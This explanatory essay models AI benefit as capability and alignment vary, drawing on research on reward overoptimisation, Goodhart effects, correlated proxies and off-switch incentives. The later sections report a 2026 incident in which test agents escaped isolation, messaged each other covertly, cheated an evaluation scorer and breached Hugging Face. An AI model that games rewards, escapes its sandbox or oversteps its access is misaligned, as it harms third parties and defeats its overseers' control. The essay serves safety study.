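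A defender of the product model could correctly object that alignment changes as the software moves, if the direction of the ideal is measured from the canteen's present state instead of its original one. When c reaches 6, the ideal is at a right angle to the software's direction, so the cosine is zero, and after that it's negative. The product model therefore holds for each small step, but a score of 0.6 measured before deployment can't be used to predict the benefit over the whole path.

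As in the product model, better alignment is most valuable in the most capable systems. Raising the cosine by 0.1 adds 2c to the gain, which is 2 points at c = 1 and 30 points at c = 15. But unlike in the product model, more capability helps only up to a point. A system does good only if its cosine is above c/20, which is 0.3 at c = 6 and 0.75 at c = 15. If we treat the A of the four test systems as a cosine, the two weak ones gain 32 and 4, the strong, well-aligned one gains 80, and the strong, badly aligned one, which the plain product ranked second, loses 60.

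This assumes that the system uses its full capability. Software that could travel 15 units but stopped at 6 would still deliver the 36 points.

### Values that the goal leaves out

In the distance example, the damage comes from having too much of something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, shows that damage can occur even if people always want more of everything, as long as resources are scarce.

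In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as possible. The model has no separate variable for capability, but how far the robot raises the proxy plays the same role.

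Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. They represent limited attention by capping the sum of the four squares at 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a utility of 20. Community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer's proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimises the proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. If the system drives diversity and well-being to zero and splits everything equally between the other two, utility is only about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

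They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. This happens because the robot could convert any remaining amount of an omitted attribute into a slightly higher score.

Whether the loss is unbounded depends on two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. When the first condition holds, a low enough floor for the omitted attribute will bring utility below any level you choose, whatever the proxy and however the robot optimises it. When the first condition fails, the robot can pursue at least one incomplete proxy without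 this guarantee of loss.

Suppose each unit of speed makes the canteen's lunch one point less pleasant, and customers value s units of speed at 4√s points. The net gain, 4√s − s, peaks at 4 points when s = 4, returns to zero at s = 16, and is −60 at s = 100. It keeps falling as long as more speed can make lunch less pleasant.

The first condition is easy to satisfy because ordinary diminishing returns are nearly enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if the attributes contribute separately, each has some minimum resource cost, and the utility gained per unit of resource falls toward zero as an attribute increases. The second condition is more debatable. A canteen's customers can eat elsewhere, which limits how miserable the software can make them. A system that controls something people can't leave can make them more miserable.

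The paper also proves that three remedies work in the model. In one, the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This is difficult because the robot has to avoid side effects on a long list of things that nobody has written down.

Alternatively, the person can intervene at regular intervals, either to change the proxy or to switch the robot off. This helps if the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only to gain something on the proxy. The person should then put the attributes with the highest utility per unit of resource into the proxy, and update the list as these change. Each step is guaranteed to be an improvement if it is small enough, so the robot must not change the world faster than people can react. It also must not interfere with their ability to change its goal. If the robot might wreck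 things arbitrarily fast, the person can guarantee no improvement, and the best option is to switch it off immediately so that nothing gets worse.

Under the paper's assumptions, combining the two remedies guarantees convergence to the best outcome, though neither does so alone. At each step, the person picks the attributes with the highest and lowest utility per unit of resource, and the robot trades one against the other while leaving everything else unchanged. An incomplete goal can therefore be harmless, but only because people keep replacing it.

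### How true value rises and falls in experiments

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the rise and fall directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy so far that true value stops rising or falls. Measuring it takes a great many human judgements, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They used its judgements on 100,000 pairs of replies to train and check smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold model scored its replies.

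They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, like the canteen's choice of schedules. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the model's behaviour had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

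best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects the early benefit of optimisation and β how quickly the benefit erodes. The formula for best-of-n has the same shape as the distance example, since 12c − c² is c(12 − c). Its gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning the decline is slower, and the gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

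The proxies must have been wrong in ways that optimisation could exploit, because the gold score in these curves peaks and then falls. If a proxy were just the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would only ever rise. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance.

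The experiment is weaker evidence about capability than it looks, because d measures how hard the researchers optimised one proxy, not how capable the language model was. When they replaced a model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same d and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the larger model didn't overoptimise more. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgement.

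*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, but a simple quadratic in d fits about as well, so the formula's logarithmic term isn't firmly established.

Khalaf and colleagues proved in 2025 that for best-of-n and some related methods, true value either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as optimisation increases. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. So an imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to eventual loss. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the trivial example of a proxy that overstates every option by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the options perfectly, so no amount of selection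 does harm. Errors matter when they favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

Sometimes true value just stops improving. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied process reward models, which grade each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the answer. Models trained on these grades achieved nearly perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated. Some of the gain in reward came from stylistic shortcuts.

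The newest of these experiments asks how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad and colleagues model a system that has learned from M comparisons between replies and may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

Benefit is limited by whichever is scarcer, optimisation or feedback. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation can't raise the achievable gain and may lead to overoptimisation. So benefit isn't the product of the two. If it were, doubling either one would always double the benefit.

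To test the part about feedback, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. They then measured each proxy's peak gold score when it chose among up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy, so the exact form is uncertain. But the peak clearly rises slowly with more feedback, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

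### Rare but enormous errors

Overoptimisation can also come from a few huge errors instead of many small ones. Suppose the canteen again chooses among n schedules, with ρ = 0.5 and σ = 10, but one schedule in a thousand now triggers a fault in the meal counter that gives it an unbeatable score. Whenever the search turns up such a schedule, the software picks it, and the customers gain nothing because it's no better or worse than average for them.

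| Schedules searched, n | Gain without the bug | Chance of finding the bug | Gain with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 1% | 7.6 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 10% | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 63% | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 19.3 | nearly 100% | 0.0 |

With a small search, the product formula works and the bug is very hard to notice. A test on 10 or even 100 schedules would probably miss it. The wider search runs into the bug because it is better at finding high scores.

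Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error, and show that the effect of pursuing U harder depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the probability of an extreme value falls at least exponentially. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly. If the sum of two independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution is very large, this is probably because one of them is enormous.

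If the errors in the proxy score are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, enough optimisation produces any amount of true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a system can get an arbitrarily high proxy score while doing no more good than before training. It can do this by behaving normally nearly all the time and very occasionally producing something with a huge error. For example, an error worth a million points on one reply in a thousand adds 1,000 to the average score. Developers often penalise KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting behaviour, but a change this rare adds very little to the penalty.

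In catastrophic Goodhart, the optimisation is wasted, but true value stays where it started. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which large errors tend to come with low true value, as they would if a schedule got its huge score by skipping the cooking. True value in their example averages 1 and can't fall below 0. If a system accepts only options that score above a high threshold m, their average true value falls towards this minimum as m rises, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is larger for lighter-tailed errors. For b = 3, a tenfold increase in the threshold cuts the average a hundredfold.

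There is some evidence that current reward models fall in the safer, light-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues scored thousands of pieces of text with two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one model's results on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with abnormally high scores. If a chatbot produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time, it would move far from its normal behaviour (a KL divergence of about 13), but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. However, the reassuring theorem requires errors to be independent of true utility, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this. They also think future reward signals might have heavy tails, because many real-world quantities do.

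### A proxy that correlates with the truth

In the selection formula, the correlation ρ is a fixed property of the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that designers usually judge a proxy by how it works within some normal range of behaviour, and that optimisation takes the system outside this range.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars can influence the flow. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well with normal human driving. But a system optimised for average speed learned to block the slip roads onto the motorway, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

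Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r is greater than zero, under a base policy (a reference pattern of behaviour). Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces less true reward than the base policy did. This definition excludes proxies that weren't positively correlated with the true reward to begin with, and it sets a clear threshold for failure, so an improvement that is merely smaller than hoped doesn't count as reward hacking.

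They also prove a lower bound. Let ΔR be the improvement in true reward over the base policy and ΔP the improvement in the proxy, each in standard deviations. Then

ΔR ≥ (1/r) × [ΔP − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the system has moved from the situations that the base policy encounters. Suppose r = 0.5. If the proxy improves by 1 and χ² is also 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.27. If the system pushes on until the proxy has improved by 1.5 and χ² is 4, the bound is −0.46, and there's no longer any guarantee of improvement. Alignment and distance interact here, because a better correlation lets a system travel further before the guarantee runs out.

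The bound suggests optimising the proxy while penalising distance from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several such penalties. This table gives the true reward (higher is better) in four of their settings, with the best penalty in each.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
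| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

With the same proxies, unrestrained optimisation did much worse than the base policy and restrained optimisation did better. In the insulin simulator, the penalty had to apply to the patient's condition as well as the system's individual actions, because doses that were each only slightly too low together pushed blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

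The penalties look better in the table than they would in practice, because the researchers could use the true reward to choose the best penalty strength. In theory, the strength should be proportional to √(1 − r²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on the same framework, also explains this rule. When the proxy's correlation with the true reward (r) is weaker, the system should stay closer to the base policy. But a designer who doesn't know the true reward has to estimate r too.

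### Does extreme optimisation have to end badly?

Some people conclude that any imperfect goal will be disastrous once a system is powerful enough. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to a hopeful reading of a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. In the experiment, language models tuned to write flawed code also began to praise Nazism and misbehave in other ways. The hopeful reading is that good behaviours may come together too, so training a model to be good in one respect might make it good in many.

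The page describes this as mildly good news about relatively weak AI systems, but expresses doubt that the result would be good if a superintelligence "went hard" in whatever direction the model represents as goodness. That direction might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. In the distance example, even a cosine of 0.95 produces a loss once c passes 19. The page also raises the separate worry that a system can have a concept of goodness without being motivated by it.

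Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a formal version of the pessimistic view in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed proxy that scores outcomes, and they compare it with two baselines. The first is an agent that acts without any information, such as a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and stays on the floor, useless but safe. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen objective and would probably destroy nearly everything people value as it rearranged the world to suit that objective. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between these two baselines.

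Under these conditions, nearly any fixed objective of this type leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. To avoid this, the designer would have to give the agent more information about what people want than is practical. The danger comes from the agent's competence, because an incompetent coding agent for an electricity grid would struggle to get even one change accepted and would be even less able to cause a blackout.

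The theorem depends on the assumption that the vast majority of outcomes are worth close to nothing and that the present state is far better than those. This seems reasonable for an agent that can rearrange everything, but much less so for one that only schedules lunches. The theorem also excludes objectives defined directly over an agent's actions, such as imitating what a person would do.

The same paper also supports the opposing side, because it proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. This corresponds to the earlier peak at c = 6, and people who are less worried about imperfect goals mostly argue that we can stop increasing capability near that point.

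One remedy is to optimise less hard. Laidlaw and colleagues list several proposals, including the quantilizer, which Taylor described in 2016. A quantilizer chooses at random among the better options instead of taking the best. Suppose the canteen's software picks at random from the top 10% of schedules by score. The average gain is about 8.7 even with the bug, because a bugged schedule comes up only once in a hundred choices. That is less than the 11.3 from taking the best of 100, but the gain doesn't collapse as the search gets wider. The drawback is that the software will almost never use an excellent schedule that occurs only once in a million.

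Khalaf and colleagues try to find the strength of optimisation at which true reward is highest, using an algorithm called HedgeTune. The algorithm needs examples with known true rewards, which are easiest to get when people can judge the results. People are least able to judge them when a system does something no one knows how to do.

Another approach is to keep correcting the goal, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy. In practice this means collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeating this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Correction also has to come before the system does irreversible damage. A canteen manager can fix a bad schedule the next day, but if a system does such damage within an hour, there is no time to collect feedback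 and retrain it.

The pessimists can reply that these limits remove much of the reason for building a very capable system. Marklund and colleagues similarly argue that the great promise of superintelligence is doing things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer, and that this relies on rewarding outcomes. A developer who holds a system back gives up some of this promise, and a competitor may not. The pessimists seem to have the better argument about a fixed, imperfect goal pursued without limit. The results that avoid loss need straight-line relationships or well-behaved errors, and there's little reason to expect either far outside the conditions in which anyone tested the goal. But whether a capable system will pursue a fixed goal without limit depends on what developers choose to build and how well their restraints work.

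A third approach is to leave the system uncertain about its goal, so that it has a reason to accept correction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Eckersley's 2018 argument that an AI system should always have some uncertainty in its objective, as well as work on the "off-switch game", which studies when a robot would let a person switch it off. For example, suppose the canteen's software estimates that a new schedule is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the customers. Going ahead has an expected value of −5, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the software can ask the manager, who knows the answer, it will go ahead only in the good case. If asking reduces the value by 1, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so asking is the best option.

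If the software becomes confident that the schedule is worth +10, it no longer has an incentive to ask, because asking would only lose it a point. It will then go ahead whether or not it's right. Goal uncertainty therefore protects people only if the system stays uncertain about the things it might have wrong. A system that has learned from a flawed proxy could be most confident where the proxy is wrong.

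## Can more capability make a misaligned system do more harm?

The plain product can't go negative, so raising C never lowers it, however bad a system's aims are. A developer who trusted the formula would be willing to turn the weak, badly aligned test system (2, 0.2) into the strong one (10, 0.2) before fixing its aims. This order seems wrong, because a system with bad aims is usually safer when it can't do much.

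Benefit is supposed to be net of harm, so a formula that can't go negative works only for systems whose failures are harmless. For such a system, an alignment of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of its effort does good and the rest does nothing. If the canteen's scheduling software spent four-fifths of its effort choosing fonts for the menu, nobody would suffer, and a more powerful version would do more useful scheduling. But if it spent that effort cutting the cooking time for chicken below what is safe, the formula would still count that effort as zero.

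### Letting alignment go negative

The usual reply is to switch to the signed product, which ranks the strong, badly aligned system last, as most people would expect.

One way to arrive at this formula is to subtract one product from another. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes dangerous capabilities and loss of control as "multiplying risk". If we take this more literally than the guide probably intends, harm equals capability times misalignment, or C × (1 − A). Then

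C × A − C × (1 − A) = C × (2A − 1)

which is the signed product. Written this way, it clearly assumes that benefit and harm both grow in proportion to C. At A = 0.9, the expected benefit is nine times the expected harm, whether C is 2 or 2 million. So for any system above the midpoint, even one with an alignment of 0.51, the formula recommends as much capability as possible.

Moving the midpoint doesn't help. If a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, the system breaks even at A = 0.8, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. But the same break-even point applies to canteen software and to a system that runs a country's power grid, where most people would want a much higher standard.

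### When harm outgrows benefit

The benefit-minus-harm model keeps the two terms separate and lets them grow at different rates. A simple version is

V = A × C − (1 − A) × C²/5

Suppose the system pursues the right goal with probability A. If it succeeds in this, it does good of size C, and if it fails, it does harm of size C²/5. At C = 5 the good and the harm are equal, and the model gives the same result as the signed product. At C = 2 a failure does 0.8 units of harm, less than half the good a success does, and at C = 10 it does 20 units, twice the good.

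In the benefit-minus-harm model, the four test systems score 1.72 for (2, 0.9), 7 for (10, 0.9), −0.24 for (2, 0.2) and −14 for (10, 0.2). The signed product ranks them in the same order, so these four cases don't distinguish the two models. The rankings differ when a well-aligned system becomes much stronger. In the table, A is 0.9 except in the last column, which gives the alignment a system of each strength needs to break even in the benefit-minus-harm model.

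| C | Product | Signed product | Benefit minus harm | Alignment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.72 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 22.5 | 20.25 | 18 | 10.1 | 0.82 |
| 45 | 40.5 | 36 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 | −110 | 0.95 |

With A = 0.9, the formula becomes V = 0.9C − 0.02C². Its slope is 0.9 − 0.04C, so the benefit peaks at C = 22.5, returns to zero at C = 45 and falls to −110 at C = 100. The curve looks like the one for overoptimisation, where a system overshoots a roughly right goal, but the cause here is a constant one-in-ten chance that the system has the wrong goal. The harm it would do in that case keeps rising as C increases.

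The break-even point comes from setting the two terms equal:

A × C = (1 − A) × C²/5

Dividing both sides by C and solving for A gives

A = C/(C + 5)

The alignment a system needs to avoid doing net harm, C/(C + 5), approaches 1 as C grows but never reaches it, so no system of finite capability has to be perfectly aligned under this model. The most misalignment a system can have without doing net harm is 5/(C + 5), which for large C roughly halves every time capability doubles. At C = 1,000, a system needs an alignment of about 0.995.

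The model also affects where effort is best spent. If alignment is stuck at 0.9, it is best to stop adding capability at 22.5, where the benefit is 10.1. Raising alignment to 0.95 moves the best stopping point to 47.5, where the benefit is 22.6. Halving the misalignment therefore more than doubles the benefit people can get from the system, provided that they then raise capability to the new stopping point.

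### Is the squared term realistic?

The square is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured how harm grows with capability. The point at which benefit returns to zero depends heavily on the power. If the harm term is C^p/5 and A = 0.9, this happens at C = 6.7 when p is 3, at 45 when p is 2, at 2,025 when p is 1.5, and at about 185 million when p is 1.2. Any power above 1 eventually gives a loss, but if the power is only slightly above 1, the loss could begin at a capability too high to matter.

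The model is justified only if harm grows faster with capability than benefit does. It isn't enough that capable systems get more access. A system that is twice as capable may get twice as many tasks and do twice as much damage in each, which makes four times the harm, but the same reasoning applies to the good it does. If harm and benefit both grow as C², the required alignment is again the same for weak and strong systems.

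A better reason is that some harms can't be reversed. The canteen soon recovers from a bad lunch schedule, but software that orders food for every canteen in the city could poison thousands of people before anyone notices, and correcting the software later wouldn't undo that. The upside doesn't grow in the same way, because there is a limit to how good a lunch can be. More generally, people can often repair small harms but not large ones, so the harm that remains after repairs grows faster than the original damage.

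Some harms, however, arrive all at once. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* points out that much of the danger from some capabilities may come when a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to reproduce a software vulnerability reliably, and that improvements beyond it may matter much less. In the long run, a step like this gives a very different result from harm that grows with the square of capability. Suppose a failure does no harm below C = 10 and 200 units of harm from then on. At A = 0.9, benefit drops from 9 to −11 at the threshold, then climbs again and passes zero at about C = 22. A developer who expected a step would want to get past the dangerous region, while one who expected harm to grow with the square would want to stay below it.

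The same paper mentions quantities that may have no such ceiling, including how many targets an attacker can reach and how fast it can exploit them. But harm can't keep growing with the square of capability, because the total possible loss is limited. The result of −110 at C = 100 depends on a failure causing a loss of 2,000. If everything the system could damage is worth 500, the expected loss from a failure is at most 50, and the model badly overstates the harm.

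Harm may also lag behind capability because of practical obstacles. The CSIS guide describes AI as helping with only some of the steps toward a harmful outcome. It cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the practical work. Computer attacks face fewer of these obstacles because they take place entirely online, so it is more plausible that harm rises steeply with capability there than in biology.

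### A falling failure rate and rising stakes

The square describes harm at a given capability. The measure in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, H = ε × r^t, gives expected harm over time, where ε is the misbehaviour rate and r^t is the size of each harm. Suppose, in an example not from the paper, that a model misbehaves on 10% of its tasks and each misstep does one unit of damage. Over 1,000 tasks, it does 100 units of damage. A later model misbehaves on only 1% of tasks, but each misstep does 20 units of damage, so the total is 200. Harm doubles even though the misbehaviour rate falls tenfold, because the damage per misstep rises twentyfold.

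The two formulas match if ε is 1 − A and r^t is C²/5. If capability doubles every year, r is 4 because capability is squared, so the misbehaviour rate has to fall by three-quarters each year just to keep the expected harm constant. After five years, the rate has to be about a thousandth of its starting value.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* uses the formula to argue that benchmarks can hide changes in expected harm. A misbehaviour rate can't fall below zero, so a chart of it flattens out as models improve, which can make it look as if little is changing. A drop from 1% to 0.1% hardly shows on such a chart, but it cuts expected harm to a tenth if the size of each harm stays the same. Expected harm can also keep growing if r is large enough. The paper offers r^t as an illustration and doesn't estimate r, so it doesn't establish whether expected harm is rising now.

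In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the model as apparently the best aligned the company had released, but also as much more capable than any earlier one and used with more autonomy. The model's skill at software engineering and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's judgement that the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any the company had released.

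The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reproduces an analogy Anthropic uses to explain the apparent contradiction. A careful, seasoned mountaineering guide can put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, presumably because the seasoned guide takes them up harder mountains, where a slip is much worse. If so, clients could still be safer with the seasoned guide on any given mountain, and the danger comes from what people attempt once they trust the guide.

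This is the developer's assessment of a risk, not a record of actual harm. The misbehaviour rate also may not keep falling to offset the higher stakes. On Anthropic's own alignment tests, the later Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that if capable models become cheap and many people run them, we have to decide whether to worry about their average alignment or about the least aligned of them. Suppose ten systems each have an independent 0.9 chance of being aligned. Their average alignment is about 0.9, but the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the average greatly understates the risk. If the aligned systems can defend against the others, the average may be the right measure.

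### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation got around the restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

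Most of the detailed figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found an unauthorised way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, which the test's designers hadn't realised. The agents looked for other ways to pass, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

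According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, and they believed the scorer would check how they got it, but the version OpenAI used did not check this.

The damage outside OpenAI appears to have been limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but it found no sign of tampering with its public models. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and went to the police. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, which seem to have held material related to the test. Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reported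 in August that OpenAI had found four other services that its agents breached.

OpenAI's investigation used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips. Experts whom Forlini consulted valued this at $4 million to $15 million, though OpenAI may have used its existing research budget rather than spent extra money. The company also paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. We can't attribute all of this to the incident, because OpenAI had separately concluded that an unreleased model called Astra posed a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

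The incident clearly shows that benefit can fall below zero. The agents were highly capable and pursued a slightly different goal from OpenAI's, which led to a loss for OpenAI and for a company that hadn't asked them for anything. A weaker model with the same tendency to cheat would probably have failed to get out. OpenAI recalls a much older program that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. That program also earned reward in an unintended way, but it could do no harm outside the game.

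We can't estimate the slope of the harm term from two such different cases, or from the July incident alone. An internal OpenAI model carried out most of that attack. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. If the two models are similar in scale, the large difference in involvement may have more to do with the internal model's persistence than with its capability. It may also reflect how many agents of each kind were running and how long they worked. We can't separate these explanations using a single incident.

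The costs are also an awkward measure of harm. Much of the money went on OpenAI's own investigation, so a more careless company would have investigated less and reported lower costs. By sharing messages, the agents could do things that no single agent could have done, so the harm depended on the number of agents as well as the capability of each.

Measuring the slope would require running the same test, safely contained, on a series of models with different capabilities but similar aims and safeguards. Since the incident, OpenAI has built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, which measures ε. A second measure would still be needed for how much damage each attempt could do. The agents' motive is also an open question. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR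 thinks a full inquiry would have to ask whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

The incident does give some evidence about oversight. OpenAI ran these tests without many of the safeguards that it uses for the public. In its later evaluation, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the usual ChatGPT software and instructions. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. (This may be a little generous, because the company had by then studied exactly what to look for.)

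Dividing the harm term by 100 in the benefit-minus-harm model means that a system with A = 0.9 stops doing net good at C = 4,500 instead of C = 45. If harm grows as the square of capability, a safeguard that stops a constant share of failures raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. To remove it, safeguards have to improve as fast as the systems they restrain, and more capable systems are also better at getting around safeguards.

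Oversight also depends on people. An internal team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals, which make it hard to blame alignment alone. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The formula includes only capability and alignment, so it leaves out security.

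Capability helped the defenders as well. Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with AI, then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. If defences improve along with attacks, harm could grow more slowly than the square suggests. But the safety rules on the commercial models the company tried first blocked the analysis of the attack data, because they didn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines.

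OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot, and so does one of the outside investigators in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That seems fair about what capable agents can now do, however harm turns out to vary with capability.

### Could a slightly wrong goal be worse than an unrelated one?

The agents in July were strongly motivated to pass their test. An agent without that motivation would have given up on the impossible task and harmed nobody. This is a mild version of the near-miss argument, according to which an AI whose goal is almost right could do more harm than one whose goal has nothing to do with human values.

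If this is true, it's a problem for every formula so far, because better alignment never makes the outcome worse at a given level of capability under the product, the signed product or the benefit-minus-harm model.

Brian Tomasik sets out the argument on his website, Reducing Suffering. He starts from the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose goal is to fill the universe with as many paperclips as possible. The result would be worthless to us, but paperclips can't suffer. An AI that almost shares human values would fill the universe with minds instead, and if it got something wrong about those minds, they could suffer on an enormous scale.

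In Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds scenario, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as it can, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the creatures have severe mental illnesses. In his SignFlip scenario, the AI has a perfect description of human values, but a sign error makes it minimise what it should maximise. A more accurate description therefore makes the result worse. Tomasik presents SignFlip as a toy example that he hopes is unrealistic.

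The canteen could have its own small version of SignFlip. Suppose its software keeps a perfect list of each customer's allergies but treats it as a list of favourite foods. If one dish in 20 contains something a given customer is allergic to, software that ignored the list would serve that customer such a dish about 5% of the time, while the software using the list this way would do so every day.

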